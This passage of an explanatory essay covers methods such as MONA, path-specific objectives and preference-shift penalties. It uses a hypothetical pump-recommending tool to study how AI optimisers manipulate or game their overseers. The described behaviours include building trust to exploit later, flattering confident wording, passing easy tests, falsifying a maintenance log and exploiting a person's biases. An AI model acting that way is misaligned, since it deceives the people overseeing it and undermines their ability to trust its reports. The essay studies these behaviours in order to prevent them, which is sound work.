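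Farquhar and Varma's team, at Google DeepMind, argue that rewarding outcomes could be dangerous in very capable systems, which may learn plans that people can't follow. The name of their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

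reward = immediate result + overseer's forecast

In the loan task, a model trained this way did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's stated nationality did not affect its decisions. In another task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA produced lower training scores but better programs. When the researchers based the overseer's forecast on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden use of nationality came back.

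The pump tool earlier cultivated the engineer's trust by writing a plain summary one day to make a confident one more effective the next. MONA would prevent this because tomorrow's approval would add nothing to today's reward. But unless the overseer valued a plain summary, the tool would write a confident one today, so MONA doesn't protect against confident wording. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent flattery within a single answer, and that a system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

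The method also rules out good plans that overseers fail to recognise. The researchers give the example of a move in the board game Go, played by the program AlphaGo, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

The safer method depends on what the solver can influence. A tool that only proposes pumps has little control over how long they last, so failure data would be a good basis for rewards. If it also kept the maintenance log, it might learn to record failures as planned replacements. An overseer's judgement of each step would then be safer.

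### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

A third way to change the reward is to leave out whatever the solver gains by changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) mark some parts of the world as "delicate", such as someone's political beliefs. It is hard to say what state would be best for these parts, and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. An ordinary system picks the action a that maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state the delicate part would be in after that action. Their system instead maximises U(a, Z_d), where Z_d is the state it would be in after some default action d. The system can still affect the delicate part, but that effect doesn't change its reward.

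For the pump tool, the default could be a plain summary with no good test result, which the engineer accepts 27 per cent of the time. If confident wording and good results both make her more likely to accept by raising her estimate of the pump's reliability, then what the tool does depends on which effects its designers exclude.

| Tool's action | Actual chance of approval | Excluding the effect of wording | Excluding all effects on her estimate |
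|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the wording | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Run a simulation that gives a good result | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

If the designers exclude only the effect of wording, the tool runs the simulation, but if they exclude every effect on her beliefs, it has no incentive to inform her. They have to decide which ways of changing her mind are legitimate, even without knowing what she wants from a pump. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call choosing what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

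They tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Three versions of the method slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Interests still changed, though, and did so somewhat even with random recommendations. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are harmless. Applying the method to real people would also require a causal model of how they respond and a way to observe states such as beliefs.

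Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, deal with those side effects directly. They use records of past choices to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare the predicted preferences with two sets they consider fairly safe, which are users' initial preferences and the preferences users would develop if the recommendations were random. The penalised recommender has to choose items that users would also value under both of these sets.

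The table shows the results for simulated users, with higher numbers meaning that users valued the chosen items more.

| What the recommender maximised | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three values together | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

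(The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept. The second recommender was trained to maximise the total, so the higher total shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that users were better off. The method would also penalise a change such as a user learning to love opera from good recommendations, if random ones would never have had that effect. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalise some harmless changes.

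It also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, the same kind needed to infer goals from behaviour. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when this assumption was somewhat wrong. But if people often click on things they would rather not see, the model may treat those clicks as preferences to be preserved.

### Limiting the harm

A company can also allow some steering but limit the damage. When the tool recommended 60 pumps in every 100, the 30 middling ones cancelled out the engineer's gains from the rest. If an independent test blocked all middling and poor pumps, the tool could recommend at most 30, and she would gain 60 units by accepting them, even if the tool still chose its recommendations to maximise approvals.

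This requires a test that distinguishes a good pump from a mediocre one, so somebody must already know part of what the plant needs. Engineering standards supply much of this knowledge for pumps, but it is much harder to write a good test for advice about someone's life.

A solver that trains against a test may also find the test's weak points. Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of a chatbot's training data, and the filter rejected a large share of them in most settings. In some cases the chatbot still became consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations the filter let through. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second test that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions.

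### Better inference, and who gains from it

Developers could try to give a solver a better understanding of people, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, instead of restricting what it learns or does. A helper that understood the engineer's goals and mistakes could find her a better pump than a solver limited by any of the safeguards above.

The same understanding could help a system exploit her. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that radiologists may be prone to the gambler's fallacy and may feel, after several normal X-rays, that one with a problem is due. Suppose the engineer similarly feels that an approval is due after four rejections. A helper that had identified this habit would give less weight to her fifth decision, or ask her to look at that pump again the next day. A system rewarded for approvals would instead show her its weakest pump fifth, when she is inclined to approve.

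But with enough decisions on record, a system that optimizes only for approval could learn this trick without inferring the habit. So for familiar decisions, better inference benefits the helper much more than the exploiter. In new situations it can benefit both. If the plant switches from water to acid, a system that has inferred the engineer's goals and fears can look for a pump that would serve her well, but it can also predict which unsuitable pump she would accept.

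Better inference also needs better data, and collecting it carries the same risk. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that people's objectives affect both the questions they ask and the answers they prefer, which makes ordinary records misleading. Suppose engineers who care most about safety usually ask about corrosion, while those who care most about cost usually ask about energy. A model trained on their choices may then predict that anyone who asks about corrosion puts safety first, and give the wrong advice to a cost-conscious engineer with a corroded pump. Asking both groups the same questions would help separate their objectives from their topics, but it would also help a seller predict more accurately what each group will accept.

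Giving the model of the engineer's goals to an independent auditor instead of the solver would provide some of the benefit with less of the risk. The auditor could use it to check whether the pumps the engineer approved were good for her. But if the company trained the solver on the auditor's verdicts, each pass or fail would give the solver up to 1 bit of information about what the auditor accepts, and the solver could start to learn the auditor's habits too.
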